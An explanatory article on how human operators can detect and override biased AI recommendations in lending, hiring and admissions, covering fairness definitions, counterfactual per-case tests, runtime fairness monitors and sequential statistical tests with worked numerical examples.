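# Overriding Biased AI Recommendations While the System Keeps Running

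## Changing one recommendation while the system runs

Banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort large numbers of loan applicants, job candidates and claimants whose files an investigator might open. In most of these settings the system produces a recommendation, which is a proposed decision on one case. The decision is what happens to the person, such as a loan or a refusal letter. An override happens between the two, when somebody replaces, reverses or sets aside the recommendation and the person gets a different outcome from the one the system proposed.

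One reason to override a recommendation is bias, meaning unjustified worse treatment of people linked to a protected trait such as sex, race or age. An organisation that suspects bias could switch the system off, but often it would rather keep the system running and correct the recommendations that look wrong. This is hard because bias tends to show up across hundreds of cases and an override usually changes only one.

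The operator is the person who watches the system in use and may change its recommendations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses the word only for someone with the training to supervise the system and the authority to override it. Operators normally work for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer), which may have bought it from a separate organisation that built it (the provider).

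In this invented example, a lender screens 1,000 loan applications a day, 700 from group A and 300 from group B. Its AI system recommends approving 420 applicants from group A (60%) and 150 from group B (50%). Four reviewers act as the operators and can change any recommendation. They have noticed the ten-point difference but do not know whether it is bias.

### Four responses to suspected bias

A reviewer's narrowest option is to change the decision in one case. She reads the file of an applicant whom the system would decline, disagrees, and approves the loan, while the system processes the other 999 applications as before.

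She might instead override the recommendations for a whole class of cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each candidate from 0 to 100. Poor sound garbles the transcript, especially for candidates whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager who knows this could set aside the score of every candidate whose recording falls below a certain sound quality, without waiting to find individual mistakes. The lender's reviewers could do the same, for example, whenever the system recommends refusing an applicant who lives on wages from several part-time jobs.

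A third option is to move some cases to a fallback (a simpler model, a rule or a manual process) while the main system continues with the rest. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected conditions. In their air traffic control example, controllers can disable one function in some situations and return to manual procedures.

Finally, the organisation can stop the system for everybody. The powers an operator needs depend on the machine. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that a factory robot working beside a person may need a stop button. For a tool that rates university applicants, they suggest it may be enough for the overseer to be able to overwrite or disregard the output and report the problem to the provider. The European Union's AI Act lists the power to override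 and the power to stop separately.

Stopping the system can also harm people, even though it looks like the cautious choice. If the lender stops its system, the 570 people it was about to approve must wait along with everyone else, and 150 of them belong to the group the reviewers are worried about. Some will miss the date on which they needed the money. There may also be too few people to take over. If a proper manual assessment takes twenty minutes, four reviewers working eight hours each will finish 96 applications and leave 904. Air traffic control is the extreme case, since aircraft in flight, as Gaube and colleagues put it, "cannot be parked or paused". Many control centres keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. A system that treats one kind of case badly may also handle others well, so stopping it can lose good recommendations along with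 the bad.

Keeping the system running also carries a risk, which falls on the people whose files no reviewer opens. The EDPS warns that when operators check only a sample, the harm may already have happened by the time anyone finds it, and errors that fall mainly on one subpopulation can go unnoticed. It also objects to using human review as a safety net for a defective system, because the presence of a reviewer can make the system look acceptable and delay its repair. It holds that a system that violates the law or fundamental rights should not run at all. That seems right for a system whose basic method is unsound, but it gives less guidance to the lender, which has a ten-point gap of unknown origin and a queue of 1,000 people. Case-by-case correction is easiest to defend when the fault is narrow and reviewers can reach the affected cases in time.

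### In the loop and on the loop

Whether a person can change a recommendation before it takes effect depends on how the organisation has arranged the work. Writers on oversight usually distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace this spatial distinction with a causal one, based on whether a decision would still be made if the person did nothing. With a human in the loop, each case waits for the person to act. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect by default, but the person can redirect them. An older ten-level scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this single step changes the person's role in kind, though the scale presents it as one more increment.

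If the lender sends no letter until a reviewer has clicked on the case, the reviewers are in the loop, and each has 250 clicks to get through every day. If all letters go out at six in the evening unless a reviewer has changed the recommendation, the reviewers are on the loop. The hours before six are then the hold window, the time between a recommendation and the moment it takes effect. When a tired reviewer neglects an application, it gets stuck under the first arrangement, while under the second the letter goes out even if it is a biased refusal.

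Whether a review happens before decisions take effect matters more than how long it is delayed. For Baum and Laux, a batch review at the end of a week still counts as intervening in the cases themselves, as long as no decision takes effect first. A reviewer who reads yesterday's log after the decision letters have gone out can only influence later decisions, for example by asking for new settings.

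Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend matching oversight to the stakes, with a human in the loop where real-time judgement can prevent harm, and a human on the loop where periodic intervention can reduce risk without slowing operations, as in fraud detection. They concede that human review can cause damaging delay in urgent cases. Baum and Laux would not assume that having a human in the loop is safer. A reviewer in the loop who clicks "approve" on everything provides no oversight, and a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better. At 250 cases a day per reviewer, automatic approval seems a more pressing concern than delay.

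*Humanwashing* (2026) objects more bluntly that placing a human in or on the loop "does little to communicate what is actually happening". The phrase "in the loop" comes from the control of machines, where the controller receives a signal showing the effect of each command. Systems that make decisions about people generally lack this feedback. The lender, for example, learns which of its borrowers default, but never whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

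### Three measures of fairness

That missing information matters for deciding whether the gap between 60% and 50% is unfair. Fairness has several definitions, and the same day's work can be fair under one and unfair under another.

Demographic parity compares the rates at which groups receive the favourable decision. It requires that

P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B).

The lender's system fails, with 0.60 against 0.50. It would meet the standard if it recommended 180 approvals in group B instead of 150.

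Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who merit the favourable decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it with loans as an example: people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In symbols,

P(approve | group A, would repay) = P(approve | group B, would repay).

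To apply it, one has to know who would repay. Suppose that an all-knowing observer could sort the day's applicants as follows.

| | Would repay | Would not repay | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| of whom the AI recommends approving | 360 (90%) | 60 (20%) | 420 (60%) |
| Group B applicants | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| of whom the AI recommends approving | 120 (80%) | 30 (20%) | 150 (50%) |

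On these figures, a reliable applicant has a 90% chance of approval in group A and an 80% chance in group B, so the system also fails equal opportunity. But the same totals could also come from a day on which exactly 420 people in group A and 150 in group B would repay, and the system recommends approving exactly those people. Equal opportunity then holds perfectly, although the approval rates still differ by ten percentage points. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ between groups.

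Individual fairness leaves group rates aside and requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give it a mathematical form. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different, and let the system assign each person a probability of each outcome. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, D, may not exceed the distance between the people:

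D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose two applicants have nearly the same income, debts and payment history, at a distance of 0.05. If the system would approve one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, the difference of 0.3 is larger than the distance, so the treatment is unfair. Measuring the distance is difficult because somebody has to decide which features make two borrowers alike. Dwork and colleagues call justifying that choice one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the measure, and they want it to be public.

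### From a pattern to a single case

A reviewer still can't tell from this which files to change. In the table, the AI would turn down 150 people in group B, 30 of whom would have repaid. If it had approved reliable applicants in group B at the same 90% rate as those in group A, it would still have turned down 15 of them by ordinary error. So about half of the 30 mistakes reflect the difference between the groups, but the totals don't show which ones. The AI also makes 40 mistakes in group A, more in absolute number than in group B. A reviewer who finds one creditworthy person among the refusals has therefore found an error, but she can't conclude from that case alone that the error was due to bias.

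Choosing overrides just to close the gap in approval rates can make things worse. If the reviewers approved 30 more applicants from group B, picked at random from the 150 refusals, approval rates would match at 60%. But on average only six of the 30 would repay, and the other 24 would get loans they could not afford. The approval rate for reliable applicants in group B would rise from 80% to 84%, still short of the 90% needed for equal opportunity. Reaching 90% takes only 15 overrides, but all of them must go to applicants who would repay. Dwork and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues both found that demographic parity has this weakness, because approval rates can match while individuals get the wrong outcome.

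Better statistics would help only up to a point. Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on every test that uses only group membership, predictions and true outcomes. Two systems can produce identical figures on all three for different reasons, and people might consider one reason fair and the other unfair. To tell the systems apart, somebody has to look at what each one uses and why, which requires assumptions beyond the figures.

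### What an operator needs

An operator could have a long hold window and still improve nothing. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

The first is causal power, meaning that the person can actually change the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't give them this power, and neither does an override button in an office where nobody acts on overrides. A person can also lack it if the option to overwrite an output lasts only for an instant.

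The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise the risk and to tell which action would reduce it. The lender's reviewers have little of this knowledge because they read single files, and any bias would show up in the totals. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, different people see the single cases and the totals. The hiring manager sees the sound quality and transcription errors for one candidate, a technician monitors fairness measures across all candidates, and each has to report to the other.

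Sterz and colleagues call the third condition self-control. The person must be able to choose an action and carry it through, which requires attention and a clear head. Their example of failure is a job watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The EDPS restates this condition as agency, the ability to override when appropriate, which shifts the emphasis from the operator's state of mind to what the employer permits. A rested and alert reviewer whose manager forbids overrides would meet the first definition but not the second.

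The fourth condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the person must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues mention a racist overseer of a university admissions tool who overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour, but ordinary conflicts of duty are probably more common. For example, a loan reviewer whose bonus depends on low default rates has a reason to leave doubtful refusals alone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, treats this partly as a question of job design, on the ground that motivating and satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely.

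Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees and don't specify how much a given setting requires. But they hold that all four conditions are necessary, and Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the last is needed. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the notices and understood enough to do so. But management wanted a high volume of notices, and many staff passed them on without a proper review.

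## Testing a single recommendation for bias

The lender's reviewers can test a single recommendation before the letter goes out, even without seeing the totals. They can run the system again on an altered copy of the file and check whether the recommendation changes. What they learn depends on which details they alter.

### Changing only the protected trait

The simplest test changes the protected trait and nothing else. If the system would refuse a woman but approve a man with an otherwise identical file, her sex made the difference. *Unbiasing on the Fly* (Mamman, Basri and colleagues, 2024) proposes running this test on every case while the system is in use. The software copies each incoming application, changes the protected traits in the copies, and runs the model on all of them. If every copy gets the same outcome as the original, the recommendation stands. Otherwise, the case goes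 to a reviewer, who sees the original, the copies with different outcomes and an explanation of how the model evaluated them, and then accepts or overrides the recommendation.

The software tries combinations of traits because a model may be biased against older women without being biased against women or older people in general. With two sexes, four ethnic groups and five age bands, there are 40 combinations, so each application needs 39 extra runs. At the lender, that makes 39,000 extra runs a day, which takes little computation with an ordinary scoring model. Mamman and colleagues present a design that they say still needs validation.

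If changing a trait flips the outcome, the reviewer has strong evidence that the trait affected this recommendation, but she learns much less if the outcome stays the same. A lender may keep race and sex out of the model's inputs, so that changing them has no effect, while bias still gets in through features that correlate with them. Suppose the lender's system scores each application between 0 and 1 and recommends approval at 0.50 or above. An applicant from group B lives in a postcode where most residents belong to group B, and she scores 0.48. Her score stays at 0.48 when the reviewer changes her group, but rises to 0.56 when the reviewer changes her postcode to the one across the road, and the system then recommends approval.

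Postcode is easy to reject as a feature because it does little to predict whether a person repays. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) takes a harder case, in which the features correlated with gender are ones that any bank would want to use. In its example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance exceeds $225,000. The rule doesn't use gender, but gender affects both salary and balance in the example's synthetic population. A woman with a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $20,000 (these figures are invented) has a total of $200,000, so the bank refuses her. It would also refuse a man with the same finances. But if she earns less because she is a woman, the man she would have been might earn $115,000 and hold $23,000. His total would be $230,000, and he would get the loan.

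The method constructs this man using a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about how gender changes the other features. It then searches the bank's records for women similar to her and men similar to him, and flags the case if the women's refusal rate exceeds the men's by more than a set margin. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), calls the usual comparison with men on the same salary idealised, because it ignores the effect gender has already had on salary.

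A bank could reply that the woman's salary is her real salary and affects whether she can repay. The disagreement is about whether a lender should be held responsible for an inequality it did not create, and no test settles that. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) describes discrimination testing as imagining what the same individual "would have been like in another life". Somebody has to decide how much about her to change, and a reviewer can't check that decision from the file.

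*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) describes a way to look for features correlated with a protected trait that the model never receives. The software starts with a refused loan application and alters it until the model approves it. A second model predicts the applicant's gender before and after the changes. In the worked example, it classifies one refused applicant as female at first and as male after either of two sets of changes that win approval. For another refused applicant, the prediction stays the same. The first applicant apparently has to look more like a man on paper to get the loan. The test is only as reliable as the second model's predictions, but it needs no theory of how gender affects salary.

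### Limiting how differently similar people fare

Individual fairness doesn't require anyone to name the suspicious feature in advance. A more general version of the rule from Dwork and colleagues multiplies the distance between two people by a constant, L, which sets how quickly the allowed difference in treatment grows:

d_out(P(x), P(y)) ≤ L · d_in(x, y).

Here P(x) is the system's output for person x, d_in measures how different two people's files are, and d_out measures how different their outputs are. If L is 2, two applicants whose files differ by 0.05 may differ in score by at most 0.10. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

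*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) identifies three weaknesses in this condition as a test for a system in use. First, it covers every possible pair of inputs, including combinations of details that no real person would have, even though unequal treatment of two impossible people harms nobody. Second, checking even one real applicant could mean comparing her with every other possible applicant, and there may be infinitely many. Third, the allowed difference in scores grows linearly with the difference between inputs, so a limit loose enough to permit a small, harmless jump in the scores also permits a large one.

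They show the problem with a toy hiring system. It takes five marks between 0 and 1, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and special skills, and adds up five subscores to give an overall score. The distance between two candidates is

d_in = √(sum of the five squared differences in marks ÷ 5).

Two candidates have skill marks of 0.20 and 0.19, and their other marks are equal. The distance between them is √(0.01² ÷ 5), or about 0.0045. Because the job requires a minimum level of skill, the subscore jumps between these two marks, and the candidates get overall scores of 0.53 and 0.50. Biewer and colleagues regard this small difference in overall score as fair. To permit it, L must be at least 0.03 ÷ 0.0045, or about 6.7.

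They then alter the system to give the skill subscore a much bigger jump. A candidate with a skill mark of 0.20 now scores 0.67, while a candidate with a skill mark of 0.13 and otherwise identical marks scores 0.49. The distance between the two candidates is 0.0313, and the gap between their scores is 0.18. They regard this gap as unfair, but with L at 6.7 the condition allows a gap of up to 0.21.

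They solve this by replacing L with a function f that can set a different allowance at each distance. In the example, f(d) is 0.001 + 8d for distances up to 0.01, 0.001 + 4d from there to 0.1, and 0.001 + 2d beyond that.

| Skill marks compared | Distance | Gap in score | Allowed with L = 6.7 | Allowed with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.19, original system | 0.0045 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.037 |
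| 0.20 and 0.13, altered system | 0.0313 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.126 |

With f, the small jump passes and the large one fails. Oddly, though, the allowance falls from 0.081 at a distance of 0.01 to about 0.041 just beyond it, so a slightly less similar pair faces a stricter limit. Biewer and colleagues offer the function only as an illustration and say that a real one would have to be more sophisticated.

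### Searching for a similar applicant who fares differently

Biewer and colleagues call the combination of the function f and the two distance measures a fairness contract. Their runtime monitor checks each real applicant against it as follows.

1. The system scores the real applicant as usual.
2. The monitor creates a hypothetical applicant by altering the real one's details, and runs the system on the result.
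3. It calculates a fairness score, f(d_in) − d_out, which is the allowed difference in output minus the actual difference. A negative score means that the system has broken the contract.
4. It alters the hypothetical applicant again. If the fairness score falls, the search continues from the new version. If the score rises, the search moves there only some of the time, and less often the bigger the rise. These occasional steps in the wrong direction keep it from getting stuck.
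5. When the time runs out, the monitor returns the lowest score it found and the hypothetical applicant who produced it.

To make cases comparable, the monitor divides the fairness score by the allowed difference. A result of 1 means the two applicants got the same output, 0 means the gap is exactly at the limit, and −1 means the gap is twice the limit. For the hiring candidate with a skill mark of 0.20 in the altered system, the result is (0.126 − 0.18) ÷ 0.126, or about −0.43, so the gap is 1.43 times what the contract allows.

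The overseer sees the system's output for the real applicant, this fairness score, and the hypothetical applicant with the output that person would have received. The monitor only submits files to the system and reads the results, so a deployer could use it on software whose workings the provider keeps secret. Biewer and colleagues developed the search partly to catch diesel cars with tampered emission controls, whose software outsiders can't inspect either.

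A negative score proves that the system broke the contract for this applicant, but a positive score does not prove that the system kept it, because the search may have run out of time before finding an unfair comparison. Biewer and colleagues warn that the display should not imply that the system treated every unflagged applicant fairly. They also suggest limiting applicants' access to the results, since the hypothetical counterpart shows which small change to a file would earn a better score.

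In the main example, a university scores applicants to a computer science PhD programme on the rank of their last university, their grade average and a test result. An employee called Unica must reject everyone below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score. The monitor gives a negative fairness score to three of the 4,096 applicants.

Alexa has a low score and would be rejected. A hypothetical counterpart who differs only in coming from the university ranked one place below Alexa's scores high enough to stay in. Unica finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not true of the other university. This may be racial discrimination, and Unica would not have found it by changing Alexa's race, because race is not among the three items.

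John has an average score and would pass, but a very similar hypothetical applicant scores much lower. Unica reads his file, finds a notorious online university, a grade average of 1.8 and a test result of 13%, and rejects him. Eugene has a top score, while his hypothetical counterpart gets an average one. Unica suspects the system overrated him, but he would pass the threshold either way, so she changes nothing.

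### Why a person has to judge the flag

The three cases show that a flag identifies two similar files with very different scores, but not which score is wrong. Alexa's score was probably too low and John's too high, and Unica needed information from outside the monitor to work that out. An override that follows a flag can also hurt the applicant, as it did John.

Some flags are false alarms because the search may compare an applicant with somebody who could not exist. Biewer and colleagues accept this because they would rather have a competent person dismiss an implausible comparison than have the software miss an unfair decision. With three flags among 4,096 applicants, this takes very little work. But the example is invented, so it doesn't show how many flags the lender's four reviewers would face.

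Even a sound comparison does not prove discrimination. Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently (or different cases similarly) without a justifying reason, and they think formal rules are largely inadequate for judging such reasons. Suppose a regulation forbids loans whose repayments exceed 40% of income. The lender must treat applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% differently, even though they are nearly identical. A monitor that changed recommendations on its own would break the regulation in this case.

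They also argue on moral grounds for leaving the decision to a person. Someone can be responsible for a decision only if she knows enough about its consequences, and without help Unica can't know whether the scores she passes on are fair. The monitor gives her some of that knowledge, so she can do more than press a button, and the university can reasonably expect her to notice and correct at least some unfair scores.

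### Who decides what counts as similar

All of these results depend on the fairness contract, so the monitor may flag a system's output under one contract and not under another. For example, the loan applicant's score rises from 0.48 to 0.56 when she moves across the road, a gap of 0.08. If the contract sets the distance between the two postcodes at 0.005, making them almost equivalent, the example function f allows a gap of only 0.041, and the monitor flags her case. If the contract sets the distance at 0.05, making the difference meaningful, f allows a gap of 0.201. Her fairness score is then 0.60, so the monitor doesn't flag her case.

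Biewer and colleagues give no default distances and call the choice of a suitable contract an open research problem. They say developers have a moral duty to find acceptable settings, as do those who can enforce good choices, such as public authorities, supervisory bodies and certifiers. They add that the contract should not be tailored to particular applicants, since that could make the monitor itself unfair. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance measure to be public. The postcode example supports this, because a lender that sets its own distances in private can make most of its flags disappear.

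Contracts of this kind miss some unfairness. The monitor targets unfairness that the system itself introduces and takes the contents of the file as given, so it would normally compare the woman with the $100,000 salary to people with similar salaries and find nothing wrong. It also doesn't check for gaps between groups. Detecting those requires software that tracks rates over many decisions, such as the tool presented in *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026).

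### Comparing with real past applicants

A monitor can look for counterparts in the organisation's own records instead of inventing them. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool called Clemont that stores every decision. For each new decision, it finds all earlier applicants who were within a set distance of the new applicant but whose outcomes differed by more than a set amount. The reviewer gets the full list, called a witness set.

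Biewer and colleagues decided against comparing real applicants only with each other. The software's ability to detect an unfair decision would then depend on whether somebody similar had applied. Gupta and colleagues see this restriction as an advantage, because a flaw that never affects two real people may not matter in practice. Their argument works better for common types of applicant than for rare ones. The lender adds 1,000 cases to its records every day, so a salaried applicant with average debts will soon have many similar cases for comparison. Someone with an unusual work history may have none, and she may be the person the system misjudges.

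Clemont compares real people, so a reviewer can't dismiss its comparisons as implausible. Within its settings, it finds every match in the records. On standard fairness data sets, Gupta and colleagues found violations in most of the models they tested. Training a model for fairness reduced the number of violations, but often not to zero. Clemont took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for image-recognition models with more than 350 million parameters.

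The main drawback of this method for overrides is that the alarm may come too late. It goes off only when the second of two similar people applies, but the first may be the one who was treated badly. If both applied today and the lender hasn't sent its decision letters yet, a reviewer can still correct either recommendation. But if the first person applied last month, her refusal has already taken effect.

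### Tests with users

It is still unclear whether a monitor like this helps people make better overrides. Biewer and colleagues planned user studies but illustrated their design only with invented examples, and they do not claim it is ready for real use. The closest evidence comes from two studies of displays that describe a system's overall bias rather than whether a single recommendation is biased.

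Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard about a system that suggests vacancies. Two of the dashboard's four measures come from the tests described above: the share of candidates whose result would change if their protected trait changed, and how often similar candidates get the same result. When asked to pick a trait and name the group that fared worst on it, 42 of the 70 participants answered correctly. But after using the dashboard, participants had a median score of only 43% on a test of whether they understood it, and those who understood it better were no more likely to find the right group. A reviewer with a flagged case has to understand what the comparison means, so this level of understanding is a poor basis for overrides.

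In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without special training granted or denied parole in 8 cases without AI, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations and charts were artificial, and each chart described the AI as a whole. The average gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with the recommendation, and 14 with the chart added. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

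The number of cases may explain the falling gap. Someone who tossed a coin for every case would have no bias, but small samples are uneven, so the same calculation would give that person average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points over 8, 16 and 32 cases. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of cases would not distort their results. Still, the falling gap is weak evidence that the charts reduced bias, because it closely matches what coin tossing would produce.

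### When a language model makes the recommendation

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a whole résumé or loan application and recommend a decision in words. Testers can still vary the protected trait, usually by changing the name. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study that gave models identical résumés under different names and asked three hiring questions, including how qualified the candidate was. It concludes that measuring a model's bias takes several different probes, so finding no bias on one question is not enough to rule it out. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the choice of test can affect the result about as much as the demographic bias the test is supposed to measure.

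Single cases are also harder to test with a language model, because it may give different answers for the same file. The monitor from Biewer and colleagues assumes that the same file always gets the same score. A reviewer would have to run each version several times. Even then, if the model approves an applicant in seven of ten runs under one name and five of ten under another, the difference could easily be chance.

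A language model can also explain its recommendation, but the explanation may not reveal the bias. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that models asked about immigration decisions answered that gender should not matter, yet slightly favored women when choosing between candidates.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for this kind of mismatch. The software varies one characteristic at a time across many applications and looks for changes in the model's decisions. It discards any characteristic that the model mentions in its reasons. A statistical test then checks whether the decisions shift in one direction more often than expected by chance, using a stricter threshold because the software tries many characteristics. The researchers applied the method to hiring, university admissions and loans, with 2,500 synthetic applications for the loan task, and found unmentioned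 biases in hiring.

The search needs many applications, so it can't show that one particular refusal was biased. But the lender could run it in advance and add whatever it finds to the list of details that the live test changes. Until then, a reviewer who sees no mention of race or sex in a model's reasons for a refusal has learned very little about whether either affected the decision.

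## Detecting bias across a stream of decisions

The lender cannot tell by testing a single file whether its ten-point gap is due to chance. Software has to track the recommendations for both groups as the system makes them and calculate how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Keeping a running count

The simplest runtime monitor for group fairness stores four numbers: how many people from each group have applied, and how many of them the system has recommended approving. It can update a group's approval rate after every application without storing any files or looking inside the model:

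new rate = (old rate × (n − 1) + x) ÷ n

Here n is the number of applicants from that group, including the new one, and x is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. At the end of the lender's day, group B has 150 approvals out of 300 applicants. If the system approves the next applicant from group B, the rate rises to 151 out of 301 and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.8. If it refuses that applicant, the gap grows to 10.2 points.

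In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) present monitors of this kind, extending designs they first published in 2023. The user writes the fairness measure as a formula, such as P(approve | A) − P(approve | B), and the monitor reports a range of plausible values for that measure after each event. In a simulated bank, the monitor for demographic parity stored 15 numbers and took 13 microseconds per update on a 2017 laptop, so computing power is not an obstacle.

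### How much of the gap could be chance

If the system treats each application independently, the usual 95% interval for the difference between two approval rates is

gap ± 1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B),

where p is a group's approval rate and n its number of applicants. For the full day this gives 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.24/700 + 0.25/300), or 10 points plus or minus 6.7. The true gap probably lies between about 3 and 17 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

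After the first 100 applications (70 from group A and 30 from group B), the same approval rates give a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The interval runs from −11 to 31 points, so group B might even be doing better than group A. A system that approved both groups at 57% would show a gap of at least ten points in either direction about a third of the time after 100 applications, and on about one day in 300 after 1,000 applications.

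Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, point out that even a fair classifier can produce very lopsided decisions in the short term. They judge a sequence only after a "burn-in" period, when the early swings have settled. The lender could do the same, but the smaller group determines how long it has to wait. Doubling the number of applicants from group A would cut the day's margin only from 6.7 points to 6.2.

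The usual interval is an approximation that works best with large samples. The monitor from Henzinger and colleagues uses a more cautious formula that holds for any sample size. It pairs applicants from group A with applicants from group B and averages the differences in their outcomes. After n pairs, the margin is

√(2 × ln(2/δ) ÷ n),

where δ is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. The lender's day yields 300 pairs and leaves 400 applicants from group A without a partner. The margin is 15.7 points, too wide to rule out chance. It drops below ten points after about 740 pairs, on the third day.

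### Checking after every case

Both intervals have a 5% chance of error if the reviewers look once, at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that updates all day makes it tempting to look constantly. If the system is perfectly fair and the reviewers test each day's applications separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% on the first day and 51% within 14 days. If they instead keep retesting all the applications received so far, the chance rises more slowly but keeps rising. Henzinger and colleagues show with a coin-tossing example that an interval with a 95% chance of being right at each moment is certain to be wrong eventually.

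They therefore offer a second interval that has at least a 95% chance of being right at every moment, however long the monitor runs. This interval is much wider, with a margin of about 34 points after the lender's first 300 pairs, and the margin doesn't fall below ten points until the thirteenth day.

A sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data, can be faster if the lender only needs to know whether there is a gap. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in terms of a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. She starts with $1. Before seeing each pair of applicants, she chooses a stake λ using only the earlier pairs, and her money then changes as follows:

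new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (x_A − x_B)).

With a stake of 0.2, her money grows by 20% when the system approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B. It shrinks by 20% when the reverse happens, and stays the same when both get the same answer. If the two groups have equal approval rates, gains and losses balance on average. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most one in 20. The lender can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if it checks after every pair.

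At the lender's approval rates, the sceptic wins on 30% of pairs and loses on 20%. The best stake is 0.2, and with it her money reaches $20 after roughly 300 pairs on average. In practice the software has to work out a good stake as it goes, so it would usually need more pairs.

| Method | Safe to check constantly? | When it would detect a steady ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | No | After about 450 applications |
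| Cautious interval for a single look | No | Third day |
| Interval valid at every moment | Yes | Thirteenth day |
| Betting test with the best stake | Yes | After about 1,000 applications, on average |

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with a standard one on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating the standard test without correction sometimes detected an unfair model sooner, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. They also corrected the standard test by halving the allowed error with each new batch of data, to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. This made it slower than the betting test in most comparisons.

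The lender may not care about a gap of one or two points. The betting test can allow for this by subtracting a tolerance from each difference, but detection then takes longer. The expected time is roughly proportional to 1/(gap − tolerance)², so tolerating five points would make a ten-point gap take about four times as long to detect.

### When the system or the applicants change

A running average reacts slowly to change. If the system treats both groups equally for 100 days and then develops a ten-point gap, the average gap ten days later is still less than one point. Counting only the last few days would reveal the change sooner, but the estimate would use fewer cases and have a wider margin of error. Chugg and colleagues prove that once a lasting gap opens, the expected wait for an alarm from their betting test is about as long as if the test had started that day. They can't guarantee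 an alarm if the gap closes again.

The cautious intervals from Henzinger and colleagues depend on the underlying approval rates staying fixed. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate what can go wrong with two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If somebody tosses one coin for a long time before switching to the other, heads and tails balance in the long run, but a monitor designed for a single fixed coin would report a bias with high confidence. The same would happen with a lender that used a model favouring group A for months and then one favouring group B. The bias was real for the people who applied in those months, so an operator would probably want that alarm.

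Guarding against hidden patterns of this kind can make a monitor useless. Henzinger and colleagues have a version for systems whose internal state is partly hidden, but it requires an upper limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. With a cautious limit in their lending simulation, the monitor took about a trillion observations to reduce the margin for demographic parity to ten points, which would take on the order of a million years at the lender's pace.

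Loans can also change applicants' credit scores, because repaying raises a score and defaulting lowers it. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that tracks the changing gap between two groups' average scores. The monitor receives each applicant's group and score, the bank's decision, and whether the person repaid. It also needs a rule for how each event shifts the group's average. In the paper's example, a repayment adds one point to the borrower's score, so it adds 1/N to the average of a group of N people. A default subtracts the same amount, and a refusal changes nothing.

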